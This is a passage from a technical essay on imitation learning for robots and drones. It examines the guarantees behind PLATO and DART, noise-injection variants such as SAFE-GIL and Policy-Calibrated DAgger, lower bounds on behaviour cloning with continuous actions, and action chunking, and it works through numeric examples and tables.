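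The proof requires this loss to be at most √ε₁, which is zero for a perfect copy. The total variation distance is within that limit, but it is the probability that two draws differ when they are coupled to match as often as possible, which independent draws are not.

Using the total variation distance as the loss fixes the first step of the proof, but δ then has to be the largest difference in cost between any two actions that the learner and expert might pick. A bell curve gives some probability to every action, including terrible ones, so δ could be close to T unless the motors or the software limit the range of actions.

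*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) raises a related objection for experts that always choose the same action in the same state. In its example, a learner fits a smooth function of one number from n exact examples. The learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but its expected 0-1 loss remains 1 however many examples it sees. Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that the analyses of DAgger and of Foster and colleagues rely on a kind of learning that is impossible with continuous actions. They also prove lower bounds for learning from expert recordings alone.

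PLATO is partly protected because its planner and learner both have some spread, so their distributions can overlap. But the spreads have to match as well as the means. In the earlier case, half the recorded steps are in open air (q = 0.1) and half are beside a tree (q = 100), which gives the learner a single variance of about 0.02. Even if its mean action is perfect everywhere, its KL divergence from the expert is about 2.6 in open air. The square root is 1.6, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The mismatch doesn't harm the drone, which just flies more precisely than necessary in open air.

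A loss based on the size of the error would suit a drone better. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the cost of the rest of the run changes gradually with the action, small errors in the action add cost only in proportion to their size. This applies to steering a centimetre to the left in open air, but next to a trunk the same error can cause a crash, so the cost may change too sharply for the result to help. The proof would still need a separate argument for the shift between the two sets of states.

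### How closely the planner has to follow

Suppose all these gaps could be closed and ε₂ = 1/T² were enough. For two bell curves with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². With T = 100, the limit is 0.0001, so

difference of means ≤ σ√0.0002 ≈ 0.014σ.

The acting planner's mean action may differ from the learner's by at most about 1.4% of one standard deviation. For a quadrotor, this limit applies to all four rotor speeds combined. If the random actions are drawn so that they match as often as possible, the two choose the same action at more than 99% of steps. With ε₂ = 1/T⁴, the allowed difference falls to 0.014% of a standard deviation.

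The earlier one-dimensional example, with the expert at +1 m/s, the learner at −1 m/s and σ² = 1, illustrates this beside a tree. The table gives the KL divergence between the acting planner and the learner, including the part due to their different spreads.

| λ | KL divergence in open air (q = 0.1) | KL divergence near a tree (q = 100) | Executed mean near the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 6.1 | +1.00 m/s |
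| 1 | 0.019 | 3.8 | +0.98 m/s |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 0.60 | 0 m/s |
| 14,900 | below 0.000001 | 0.0001 | −0.99 m/s |

Only the last row meets the limit of 0.0001 in both places, but in that row the drone flies toward the tree almost as fast as the learner would. At λ = 1 the drone avoids the tree, but the divergence is about 38,000 times the limit.

Because ε₂ only has to be of the order of 1/T², an engineer could set it to 100/T² and accept a shift term ten times as large. Even then, λ would have to be about 1,400, and the drone would still approach the trunk at 0.87 m/s.

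The theorem limits how much the planner can differ from the learner in every state, so the state where they differ most, such as one beside a tree, determines λ for the whole flight. A λ large enough to meet that limit leads to the same crashes as DAgger, while a λ small enough for safe flight breaks the limit wherever the planner overrides the learner.

Schulman and colleagues had a much easier version of this problem. Their method keeps a new policy close to the previous one, and both policies act on the machine anyway, so a strict limit mostly slows learning. In PLATO, a strict limit keeps a safe planner's actions close to those of an unsafe learner.

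### Averaging over states

Schulman and colleagues did not enforce their limit in every state either. They called that impractical because of the number of constraints, and limited the average KL divergence over the visited states instead. The two versions performed similarly in their experiments. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* later gave a performance bound for the average version, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses a bound of the same kind.

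The two-drone argument allows a similar change in PLATO. The chance that the drones have separated by a given step is at most the sum of the total variation distances at the earlier steps, each averaged over the states the acting planner visits. A tree that the drone meets in one flight out of a thousand therefore adds very little to the bound.

In a dense forest, the drone constantly encounters trees. At λ = 1 in the example, the total variation distance beside the tree is about 0.96, so a single such step brings the limit on the total probability close to 1. In open air, Pinsker's inequality allows a distance of up to 0.10 per step, so the limit becomes uninformative after about ten steps.

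A better inequality could improve the figure for open air, but hardly the one for the tree. If the planner prevents a crash that the learner would have had, the two drones really are in different states afterwards, because one is still flying and the other is on the ground.

### What the experiments support

The conflict weakens as the learner improves. In the one-dimensional example, the executed mean always lies between the expert's action and the learner's, so once those two agree, it is close to both for any λ, and the drone can avoid the tree without departing far from the learner's action. But a learner that agrees with the expert in every state it can reach will fly well however it was trained. The theorem would be most useful earlier, while the learner still makes dangerous mistakes, but that is when its condition is hardest to reconcile with the drone's safety.

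The conflict between safety and the proof's guarantee can return when the surroundings change. When the environment switched from canyon to forest, the planner protected the drone by departing from the learner's suggestions. This increased the divergence between the two, which the theorem requires to stay small.

The evidence for a useful compromise is therefore experimental. A middle range of λ worked in the simulated forest, but the theorem does not explain why, because it does not show that the same λ gives both safe training and good final performance.

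One possible explanation is that the learner can succeed without meeting the proof's requirement that training states occur about as often as they will when it flies alone. The network may only need enough examples of drifting towards a tree, each labelled with how to avoid it. A planner that follows the learner in open air and overrules it near the trunk supplies those examples. If this explanation is correct, the useful range of λ will depend on the obstacles, the vehicle's speed and how quickly it can turn, so an engineer would have to find it again for each new machine.

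## DART: adding noise to the expert's actions

Laskey and colleagues published DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) in 2017. The software adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands before the command reaches the motors. The disturbances push the machine off course and the expert steers it back, so the recordings contain recoveries that an undisturbed demonstration would lack. DART works with any expert that can perform the task, including a person with a joystick, whereas PLATO's expert has to be a planner with a model of the vehicle and a map of the obstacles.

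Engineers have long added noise to control signals when estimating a model of a machine from recordings, because recordings of only its usual path contain little information about how it behaves elsewhere. The noise is often isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Laskey and colleagues wanted noise that resembles the trained policy's errors, so that the demonstrations pass through the states the policy will later reach by mistake.

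### The loop

DART alternates between collecting demonstrations and adjusting the noise:

1. The expert performs the task several times. At each step the software stores the expert's intended action as the label, adds a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and sends the sum to the motors.
2. The program trains a policy on all the demonstrations collected so far.
3. For each recorded state, the program computes the difference between the policy's action and the expert's. The policy only makes predictions here, and the machine doesn't move.
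4. The program sets the covariance of the noise, which describes its strength and direction, to match these differences.
5. The program rescales the covariance to the total error that the engineer expects from the finished policy.
6. The next round of demonstrations uses the new noise.

Let e be the policy's action minus the expert's at one step, written as a column with one entry per control. The noise covariance is

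Σ̂ = average of e·eᵀ over the recorded steps,

Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) × Σ̂.

The trace, tr Σ̂, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the average squared size of the difference. The number α is the engineer's estimate of the finished policy's total squared error over a run of T steps, perhaps based on similar tasks. If the machine has only a few discrete actions, the program instead replaces the expert's action with a different one chosen at random, at the same rate as the policy and the expert disagree on the recordings.

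In their simulations, Laskey and colleagues measured the differences on held-out demonstrations. A network fits its training data more closely than new data, so measuring on the training data would have made the noise too weak.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a gripper moves in a plane, and each action is a sideways and a forward velocity in centimetres per second. At four held-out steps, the policy's action differs from the expert's by (3, 1), (−3, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average squared difference is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 sideways and 1 forward. The average product of the sideways and forward differences is (3 + 3 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1. Σ̂ therefore has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places.

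The resulting noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 cm/s sideways and 1 cm/s forward. A push to the right tends to come with a push forward, as in the policy's largest errors. The trace of the noise's covariance matrix is 6. If the engineer expects the finished policy to have an average squared error of 18 per step, DART multiplies every entry in the matrix by 3, which raises the standard deviations to 3.9 and 1.7 cm/s.

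The formula does not preserve the sign of an error. Suppose the policy always moves left 2 cm/s faster than it should. The noise then has a sideways standard deviation of 2 cm/s, but it is drawn anew at each step and is equally likely to push left or right. At ten steps per second, the policy would drift 20 cm in ten seconds, while the random pushes would typically add up to only 2 cm, even if the expert never corrected them. Demonstrations with this noise would rarely reach the states that the policy drifts into. In their November 2017 account of the method, Laskey and colleagues said they were considering noise models that better capture how errors develop over time.

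### The bound and the comparison with cloning

The theory behind DART limits the shift in the policy's total error between the noisy demonstrations and its own runs. If the error at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

shift ≤ T√(KL/2).

The KL divergence in this formula compares complete runs by the learner with complete runs by the noisy expert. The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, because the average of a total between 0 and T can differ between two sets of runs by at most T times their total variation distance. Noise that makes the expert's runs more like the learner's therefore lowers the bound on the shift.

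Computing this divergence would require the states that the finished policy reaches, but that policy does not exist yet. DART instead uses the states from the noisy demonstrations, so the learner never has to act. The covariance formula gives the best-fitting bell curve for those states, so it minimises a substitute for the quantity in the bound.

Laskey and colleagues also offer a proof that noise improves on behaviour cloning. An expert without noise always chooses the same action in a given state. If the learner can choose any other action, it can produce runs that the expert never would, so the KL divergence is infinite. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite. They conclude that DART's bound is lower because it is finite and behaviour cloning's is infinite.

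This argument only weakly supports DART because it applies to Gaussian noise of any strength, as long as the noise affects every control. So it gives no reason to match the noise to the learner's errors.

The bound can also be useless when the divergence is finite. The shift can never exceed T, and the bound is at least T once the KL divergence reaches 2. If the finished policy's errors match Σ exactly on average, and the policy also has random variation with covariance Σ, each step adds half the number of controls to the divergence. With one control and 100 steps, the divergence is 50 and the bound is 500, five times the largest possible shift. For a simulated humanoid with 17 controls and 500 steps, the bound is about 23,000, although the shift cannot exceed 500.

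The finite side of the comparison also requires a learner that chooses its actions partly at random. A network that outputs one definite action has an infinite divergence from any bell curve, so both sides would be infinite. The case for DART therefore has to come from experiments, although later theory better explains why noise helps. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) summarises a 2025 result as showing that noise in the expert's actions can reduce exponential compounding error.

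### Simulated walking robots

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling: Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner had the same architecture. To make the task harder, the team kept only 50 steps from each demonstration. They set the noise strength directly from the measured differences, without rescaling it.

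DART's policies performed about as well as DAgger's on all four robots, while behaviour cloning performed worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computation time. It could retrain the learner after every 25 demonstrations, whereas DAgger retrained it after each one. A version of DAgger that retrained less often saved time but performed much worse.

DART and DAgger differed far more in reward during data collection than in final performance. On Humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5%, while DAgger ran policies that earned over 80% less than the expert. Reward is a rough guide to physical damage, since a small drop in the average could include an occasional bad fall. But a real humanoid that performed as badly as DAgger's early policies would probably fall often.

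Isotropic noise of a fixed strength did poorly. To test whether direction or strength mattered more, Laskey and colleagues also tried randomly generated covariances scaled to three strengths. At the middle strength, the random covariances worked as well as DART's. At the other two, the learner's error could be much higher. On these robots, the strength of the noise seems to have mattered more than its exact direction. DART's advantage is that it estimates a suitable strength without testing several.

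### Human experts and two household tasks

Laskey and colleagues tested DART with human experts on a Toyota HSR, a mobile robot with one arm. Using camera images, the robot had to push food packages aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. The four experts had experience in robotics but not in imitation learning. Each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each of three conditions, whose order varied, so every policy trained on 40 demonstrations.

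| Condition for the last 30 demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| No noise (behaviour cloning) | 49% |
| DART, covariance multiplied by 3 | 79% |
| DART, covariance multiplied by 6 | 72% |

The robot succeeded if it identified the bottle and cleared a path to it. It then grasped the bottle with a pre-planned movement. The person judging success did not know which policy was running.

The paper reports a 62% relative increase in performance, which is an absolute gain of 30 percentage points. The team tested policies 20 times from different starting positions. If they did so for each of the four experts, DART succeeded in about 63 of 80 trials and cloning in about 39, a relative increase of 62%.

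A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, although four experts are too few to represent people in general. The results for the two noise strengths differ by only about five successes. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human experts. This is plausible, but the difference is too small to establish it.

Laskey and colleagues also tested DART on bed-making with the same type of robot. One policy chose where to grasp the sheet, and another decided whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed. The researchers added noise to the grasping position, and DART's covariance formula put more of the noise in the horizontal direction, where the position of the sheet's edge varied more and the policy made larger errors. With unfamiliar objects lying on the bed, the DART policy covered 97% of the bed and the cloned policy covered 63%.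 Part of the gain may have come from failed grasps in the noisy demonstrations, because the cloned policy had seen few failures and could not recognise when to try again.

Correcting the robot while controlling it also suits people better than labelling a learner's run afterwards. Laskey and colleagues argue that people can normally cope with small disturbances to the action they are already taking. However, neither household task required much precision to avoid damage, since the cupboard task included pushing objects and a badly placed grasp on a sheet does little harm.

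### Noise near obstacles

In DART, the learner never chooses an action, but the machine executes the expert's action plus noise, which can make a safe action unsafe.

Suppose a pilot flies a drone between trees, and the software adds sideways velocity noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, redrawn every 0.1 seconds. If the pilot takes 0.3 seconds to react, three disturbances act before the first correction. Together they typically move the drone about 9 cm. They move it more than 26 cm in roughly one of every 370 0.3-second intervals, or about once every two minutes of flight. The pilot has to keep at least 26 cm of extra distance from every trunk, and more if the drone is slow to change direction.

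Disturbances drawn from a bell curve have no maximum size, so even a generous margin doesn't rule out a collision. An engineer can cap them, but then some actions have zero probability, and DART's comparison with cloning relies on every action having some probability. The finished policy may also need to escape from a position very close to a tree, and demonstrations with a larger margin won't include an example of this.

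*SAFE-GIL* (2024) describes a method that pushes the machine towards obstacles to obtain such examples. It computes the most dangerous direction from a model of the machine and varies the strength of the push at random, because constant pushes at full strength would bring the machine too close to the obstacles. In one experiment, a person flew a physical Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, while the software applied these pushes. The finished policy had no collisions in 20 test flights across four obstacle layouts, while a cloned policy collided in 20% to 80% of its flights, depending on the layout.

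The person's task is harder than under ordinary DART because the disturbances are chosen for a purpose and don't average out. *SAFE-GIL* acknowledges that strong disturbances can be hard to compensate for and proposes a safety filter during training, which would override the combined command shortly before a collision. If the filter's model was accurate, neither the learner nor the noise could easily crash the drone. In the same project, a filter on the cloned policy still allowed collisions in 40% of flights through one layout, because the filter's model left out the delay between a command and the drone's response.

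Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, avoided the physical risk by collecting noisy demonstrations in simulation and then flying the trained policy on a real Crazyflie. It completed 9 of 12 real flights without a collision, compared with 3 of 12 for a policy trained by cloning. They warn that disturbances above a certain strength can push a robot into states it cannot recover from. Recordings of these failures are not useful for training, and on a real machine each failure would be an accident.

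The evidence on whether DART reduces collisions is mixed. *SAFE-GIL* reports no safety gain on a simulated wheeled robot, but Qiu and colleagues found some improvement on a simulated four-legged robot. Both teams were promoting a competing method, and Ciftci and Bansal were on both, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. DART's limited effect on safety is still easy to explain, because it sizes its noise by how badly the learner copies the expert, and a small copying error beside an obstacle matters more than a large one in open space.

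### When the expert corrects badly

DART also assumes that the expert performs as well with noise as without it. A planner can come close to this, but a person reacts late. If the delay is 0.3 seconds, the recording pairs each camera image with a correction for a disturbance that happened a few images earlier. Strong noise increases the error in these labels, and the policy may learn to copy the delay.

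An expert can be unreliable for other reasons. In a simulated racing task, Qiu and colleagues used a scripted driver that steered towards the nearest point on a planned route. It drove sensibly near the route but gave aggressive commands far from it. DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning because the learner kept reaching states in which the scripted driver gave bad labels. Adding random noise to the driver's actions improved on plain cloning, probably because the car stayed close enough to the route for the driver's corrections to make sense.

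If the demonstrations are of mixed quality, noise can also make a policy reproduce their mistakes more reliably. In *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022), Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues simulated an excavator that had to remove a layer of soil about a metre deep. Some demonstrations dug to the right depth and others were too shallow. DART produced a policy that dug steadily but not deep enough. A policy trained without noise, with extra weight on the better demonstrations, missed the correct position because its errors compounded. They got the best results by combining noise with weighting, so that better demonstrations had more influence on both the policy and the noise.

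DART has another problem when the expert can perform well in several ways. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) points out that DART assumes a single best action in each state. If a pilot sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy trained to reduce squared error may average the two and fly straight ahead. DART would then count the distance between this average and the pilot's choices as error, and add more sideways noise in front of the tree.

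### A flapping-wing vehicle

Some machines tolerate very little noise. In *Constrained Imitation Learning for a Flapping Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, K. C. and Lee (2022) trained policies to keep a simulated vehicle, modelled on a monarch butterfly, hovering in place. The expert was an optimisation program that took over 100 seconds to choose the 60 wing settings for each flap. A flap lasts 0.085 seconds, so the program was too slow to control a real vehicle. The trained network took less than 0.0001 seconds. All the noisy demonstrations took place in simulation.

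Even a minor change to the wing settings threw the vehicle far off course. K. C. and Lee therefore multiplied DART's covariance by 0.0001, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1% of the measured error. DART's rescaling step is meant to match the noise to the finished policy's error, but here they used it to limit the noise to what the vehicle could withstand.

Across 12,291 simulated starting conditions, DART's policy kept the error below 0.0076 once the vehicle had settled, compared with 0.0204 for DAgger, even though DAgger had a larger network and more initial training data. With behaviour cloning, the error began to grow again after about 50 flaps. The comparison covers only one simulated vehicle and one task.

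DART was no faster in this case. Both methods took a little over two hours because they repeatedly called the slow optimisation program. A third method, proposed in the same paper, trained the network to make no correction when the vehicle was exactly on course. It reached an error limit of 0.0074 in 45 minutes without new demonstrations. Adding noise is therefore not the only way to stabilise a policy that learns only from an expert, at least when engineers know what the policy should do at the target state.

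### Moving the noise calculation offline

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, released in September 2026 by Jenny Wang and George Kantor, lets the expert demonstrate without noise in the controls. The program later creates recovery examples around the recorded path. It still uses DART's covariance formula to base the noise for these examples on the learner's errors.

The task is to guide a robot arm through a narrow, cluttered space to an engine lever. The learner is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random numbers and removing noise from them in many small steps. The program estimates the shape of the covariance without moving the arm, by giving the policy observations from the expert's recordings and comparing the policy's predicted movements with what the expert did next.

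Estimating the final error, DART's α, is harder. If the learner acted alone in the simulator, it might take a different but equally good route, and its distance from the expert's path would then not measure its error. Wang and Kantor therefore blend the expert's and the policy's actions by adding noise to the expert's action and letting the policy remove it. As the noise increases, the result moves from the expert's action toward the policy's own choice. The program runs the simulated arm at 13 blending levels, measures how far it settles from the expert's path, and extrapolates to full control by the policy. It discards runs that diverge from the path, so the estimate may miss the learner's worst errors.

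The program then shifts recorded positions by random amounts drawn from this noise and computes a smooth movement from each one back to the expert's path. The data come from several sources, and some of them involve the learner acting:

| Data | Who controls the arm |
|---|---|
| 500 initial demonstrations | Expert |
| Corrections added in each round | Learner, until the expert takes over |
| Shape of the noise | Nobody, because the policy only makes predictions |
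| Strength of the noise | A blend of expert and learner, in simulation |
| Recovery examples | Nobody, because the program computes them |

The corrections come from HG-DAgger. In these experiments, the expert was a path-planning program that intervened when the arm was about to collide or had stopped making progress. The learner ran only in simulation, including in a photorealistic copy of the team's physical test setup, so no hardware was at risk.

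On a simplified flat arm with three links, behaviour cloning succeeded in 68% of trials. Over five rounds, HG-DAgger rose from 79.9% to 87.3%. The version with calibrated noise rose from 82.0% to 89.3%, an average gain of 2.8 percentage points over HG-DAgger. Calibrated noise performed about as well as the best of several fixed strengths that Wang and Kantor tried. The best strength fell as the learner improved, which supports DART's practice of updating the noise between rounds.

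In the photorealistic simulation, calibrated noise gave 68.8% success after one round and 63.4% after two, while HG-DAgger stayed near 58%. These figures are averages over only three training runs, with standard errors of 4 to 6 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The recovery examples were also imperfect because the program changed the arm's recorded position but reused the original camera image.

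If used on a real arm as described, the method would let the learner control the arm between corrections, so the expert would not be the only one in control. A laboratory could try calibrating the noise on the initial demonstrations and leaving out the correction rounds. The blended runs could remain in the simulator. However, Wang and Kantor added recovery examples only around the corrections, so their results do not show how well that safer version would work.

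## What data from an expert alone cannot teach

Consider a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from the correct course. At each step it moves according to

x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u(t),

where u is the control action. Without control, any deviation grows by half at every step. The expert chooses u = −1.2x, which shrinks a deviation to 30% of its size at every step.

Suppose every demonstration starts exactly on course. Then x stays at 0, the expert always chooses 0, and the recordings contain only zeros. A learner of the form u = −kx fits them perfectly for any value of the gain k, which sets the strength of its correction. The machine is stable only if k is between 0.5 and 2.5, and nothing in the recordings favors a gain in that range. A learner with a gain of zero has no error on either training or held-out demonstrations. But when it controls the machine alone, a deviation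 of 0.001 grows to about 3.3 in 20 steps and about 11,000 in 40.

More demonstrations of the same kind only add more zeros. With DAgger, the learner would drift off course, the expert would label the state x = 3.3 with the action −4.0, and the next policy would have the right gain, but the machine would already have drifted that far. Disturbing the expert gives the same information with a much smaller deviation. If the software adds 0.1 to a single action, the machine moves to x = 0.1, the expert responds with −0.12, and the ratio of that response to the state is the gain.

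Two theoretical papers from 2025, with two authors in common, examine when recordings of an undisturbed expert are insufficient and what has to change.

### Unstable machines

Simchowitz and colleagues study machines with continuous states and actions. The expert always chooses the same action in the same state. The learner receives n recorded runs of T steps each and does not know the machine's dynamics (the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state).

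They compare two errors. The training error is the distance between the policy's actions and the expert's, in the states the expert visits. The execution error is the extra cost when the policy runs alone. If the machine may be unstable without control, then in the worst case

execution error ≥ c × min(2ᵀ·εₙ, 1).

Here c is a constant, and εₙ is the training error that a good method can reach with n demonstrations. The bound applies to every method that uses only the recordings, including reinforcement learning from recorded data, and to every type of policy, even one that acts at random or remembers the whole run. The expert controls the machine well, and both the expert's behaviour and the machine's dynamics are smooth, meaning they change gradually from state to state.

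In one version of the theorem, εₙ is 1/n. Each extra step in the task then doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep the bound the same, and a 20-step task needs about a million.

"In the worst case" means that for any method there is some machine and expert on which it fails this badly. The theorem covers tasks of up to ½·e^(d/8) steps, where d is the number of state variables, so a 100-step task needs at least 43 state variables. With the 13 numbers that PLATO's planner received, the theorem would cover only two steps. It therefore rules out a general guarantee for learning from recordings, but does not prove that cloning fails on a quadrotor. The one-number machine above illustrates the difficulty but is too simple for the theorem to apply.

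### Two machines with identical recordings

One would expect fewer problems with an open-loop stable machine. If two copies of such a machine start in slightly different states and receive the same actions, the gap between them shrinks exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning can fail even here, although the expert also keeps the machine stable. The lower bound becomes

execution error ≥ c × min(1.05ᵀ·εₙ, 1/(M·L²)),

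where L and M limit how sharply the policy's action, and the slope of that action, can change with the state. The factor 1.05ᵀ doubles about every 14 steps. It is about 130 at T = 100 and 17,000 at T = 200.

This bound applies only to policies that the paper calls simple, meaning that their average action is a smooth function of the current state and any randomness has the same distribution in every state. Simple policies include smooth networks that output one action and smooth networks that output a bell curve with a fixed spread, like the learner in PLATO.

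The proof uses a pair of machines. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two controls, u and v. With one of the paper's parameters set to 0.4, they are:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both machines settle down if nobody controls them. In machine 1, x alone would grow by 40% a step, but its link with y pulls it back.

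Suppose all demonstrations start with x = 0. Both experts choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, x stays at 0, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step, so the recordings from the two machines are identical.

A learner that copies this behaviour uses u = ax − 0.6y, and the recordings contain no information about a. The next x is then (1.4 + a)x in machine 1 and (−0.9 + a)x in machine 2. To be safe on both machines, the learner needs both multipliers to lie between −1 and 1, but they always differ by 2.3, so no value of a works.

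| Learner's a | Multiplier of x in machine 1 | Multiplier of x in machine 2 | A deviation of 0.001 after 20 steps on the worse machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.3 | about 17,000 |
| 0.9 (expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 | about 17,000 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 | 0.84 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 | 0.016 |

Each expert stabilises its own machine and destabilises the other one. The best compromise, a = −0.25, slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

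A learner that does nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not copy the expert's action of −0.6y, so it would make a lasting error in the states the expert demonstrated. Copying that action cancels the effect of y on x, and that effect kept machine 1 steady.

x can grow only after something moves it away from zero. In the full proof, half the runs start in another part of the state space, where the expert's action is a curved function that no learner can recover exactly from n examples. The learner's first action in those runs is therefore slightly wrong and leaves x a little off zero. The smoothness condition matters because a smooth policy is almost linear near zero, with a single value of a. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help, because two copies of the machine that receive the same random draws still separate at the same rate.

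A second version of the theorem shows that the large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink as the task gets longer or the data set grows, while the expert's own cost is zero. A few rare runs therefore cannot account for the whole effect.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on this construction. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell but the policies performed worse when run, so a laboratory that relied on held-out error would have mistaken the decline for progress. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the machine was stable and the effects of those actions died out.

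### Ways around the lower bounds

Suppose the learner knows that a machine follows either x(t+1) = 1.5x + u or x(t+1) = −1.5x + u, but not which. A policy that varies with time or has memory can still bring the deviation x to zero. The time-varying policy could apply u = −1.5x at odd steps and u = +1.5x at even steps. One of these actions cancels the deviation completely, and in the worse case the deviation triples first. A policy with memory could instead infer the sign of the coefficient from the result of its first action.

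A policy could also choose between the two actions by tossing a coin at every step. After six steps, the deviation is zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise 729 times its original size. For broader classes of random policies such as this one, the paper gives only a weaker lower bound, in which large errors are rare.

Each of these policies gets around the stable-machine bound in the case constructed for it, but none can overcome the bound for unstable machines with many state variables. They also move some of the experimentation to deployment, even if training was completely safe. The recordings do not contain the missing information, so the finished policy either finds it by trying actions on the real machine or risks a temporary increase in the deviation.

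If the states in the demonstrations cover a region smoothly, plain behaviour cloning works, even on a machine that is unstable without control. The expert must also keep the machine stable, the expert's policy and the learned policy must both be smooth, and the training error must be small enough. The execution error is then at most a constant times T times the training error, plus a term for states near the edge of the covered region. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can spread the states this way if the controls can move the machine in every direction.

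**Known dynamics.** The difficulty in the two-machine example disappears if the learner knows it is controlling machine 1, because any a between −2.4 and −0.4 is then safe. In general, a learner that knows the dynamics can limit its search to policies that stabilise the machine, although the search may take a lot of computation. When a policy stabilises the machine, the execution error is at most a fixed multiple of the training error. In the opening example with k = 1.2, the multiple is about 4.6, whether a run lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

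This exception matters for an expert that plans with a model, as PLATO's does. The laboratory already has an approximate model of the dynamics, so it can simulate a candidate policy without moving the hardware and reject the policy if small deviations grow. In the opening example, someone who knows the number 1.5 can rule out a gain of zero without any demonstrations.

An unstable policy can pass the check if the model is inaccurate. If the true number is 1.8, a policy with k = 0.7 looks stable in the model, where deviations shrink to 80% of their size at each step, but on the real machine they grow by 10% per step. A policy with k = 1.5 would be stable in both cases, so a policy should pass the check by a wide margin.

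This check is also harder for some policy inputs than for others. A policy that reads the drone's position and speed needs only a model of the motion, but a camera policy also needs simulated pictures. PLATO avoids modelling the sensors, which makes the check harder. Stevšić and colleagues could have used it more easily because they calculated the laser readings from the drone's position.

### Why discrete actions are easier

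These results are much worse than the εT² bound for behaviour cloning, and worse still than the result of Foster and colleagues, who found no quadratic growth with T when the expert is consistent and the training objective is suitable. The two sets of results are compatible because, as Simchowitz and colleagues explain, the earlier analyses measure how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, which makes sense for words in a sentence or moves on a chessboard.

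If a policy presses the same button as the expert, the machine moves to exactly the same next state, so there is no small error to grow. A policy that chooses a rotor speed is slightly off at nearly every step, so ε, the probability that its action differs from the expert's, is close to 1, and the εT² bound does not rule out even the worst possible performance.

Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values doesn't remove the problem. If the values are 0.001 apart, an action can still be wrong by 0.0005. In the opening example with a gain of zero, a deviation of that size grows to more than 1 after 19 time steps.

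### Executing short sequences without feedback

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to keep errors from growing exponentially when only the expert acts during training. For open-loop stable machines, changing how the policy issues its actions is enough. (This Zhang is not the lead author of the 2015 drone paper.)

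In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts several actions, and executes them in order before observing the state again and predicting the next sequence. Engineers already use this widely on robot arms, usually to give the network time to compute and to keep the motion consistent.

Less feedback can make a machine more stable. Suppose the machine follows x(t+1) = 0.8x + u, so deviations shrink when u = 0, but the learner has wrongly adopted u = −2x. Applying feedback at every step multiplies the deviation by −1.2 each time, so it grows.

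If the learner instead predicts four actions at once, it needs a model of how x will change. Suppose it uses the incorrect model x(t+1) = 1.5x + u, under which its actions would make each deviation halve and change sign. Starting from x = 1, it predicts the actions −2, 1, −0.5 and 0.25. On the real machine, x becomes −1.2, then 0.04, −0.47 and −0.12. The deviation has shrunk by 88%, whereas four steps with feedback would have doubled it.

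The predicted actions shrink toward zero because the imagined machine settles down, and the real machine's stability then removes most of what remains. The imagined dynamics need not be accurate. In most networks they are not explicit, because the network only outputs a sequence of actions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided the sequence is long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine's stability and the policy's steepness. The policy's squared deviation from the expert's run is then at most its squared training error times a constant that does not depend on T. Making the sequence longer than required brings little further benefit in the theory.

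The proof assumes that the predicted actions would stabilise the learner's model of the machine. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. If the network in the example predicted −2 four times in a row, x would end at −5.5. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to enforce the assumption.

The real machine also has to be open-loop stable. Suppose a learner on the unstable machine from the opening example has exactly the right gain of 1.2 but slightly misjudges the dynamics, using 1.4 instead of 1.5. With feedback at every step, it shrinks a deviation of 1 to 0.0002 in seven steps. If it plans all seven actions in advance, the deviation ends at 1.3 and is growing by about half per step.

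Robot arms often meet the condition because the policy only sets where the gripper should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and corrects disturbances on the way. In PLATO's experiments, the policy set the rotor speeds directly. Chunking would be a poor choice there because a drone tilted by a gust does not right itself at fixed rotor speeds.

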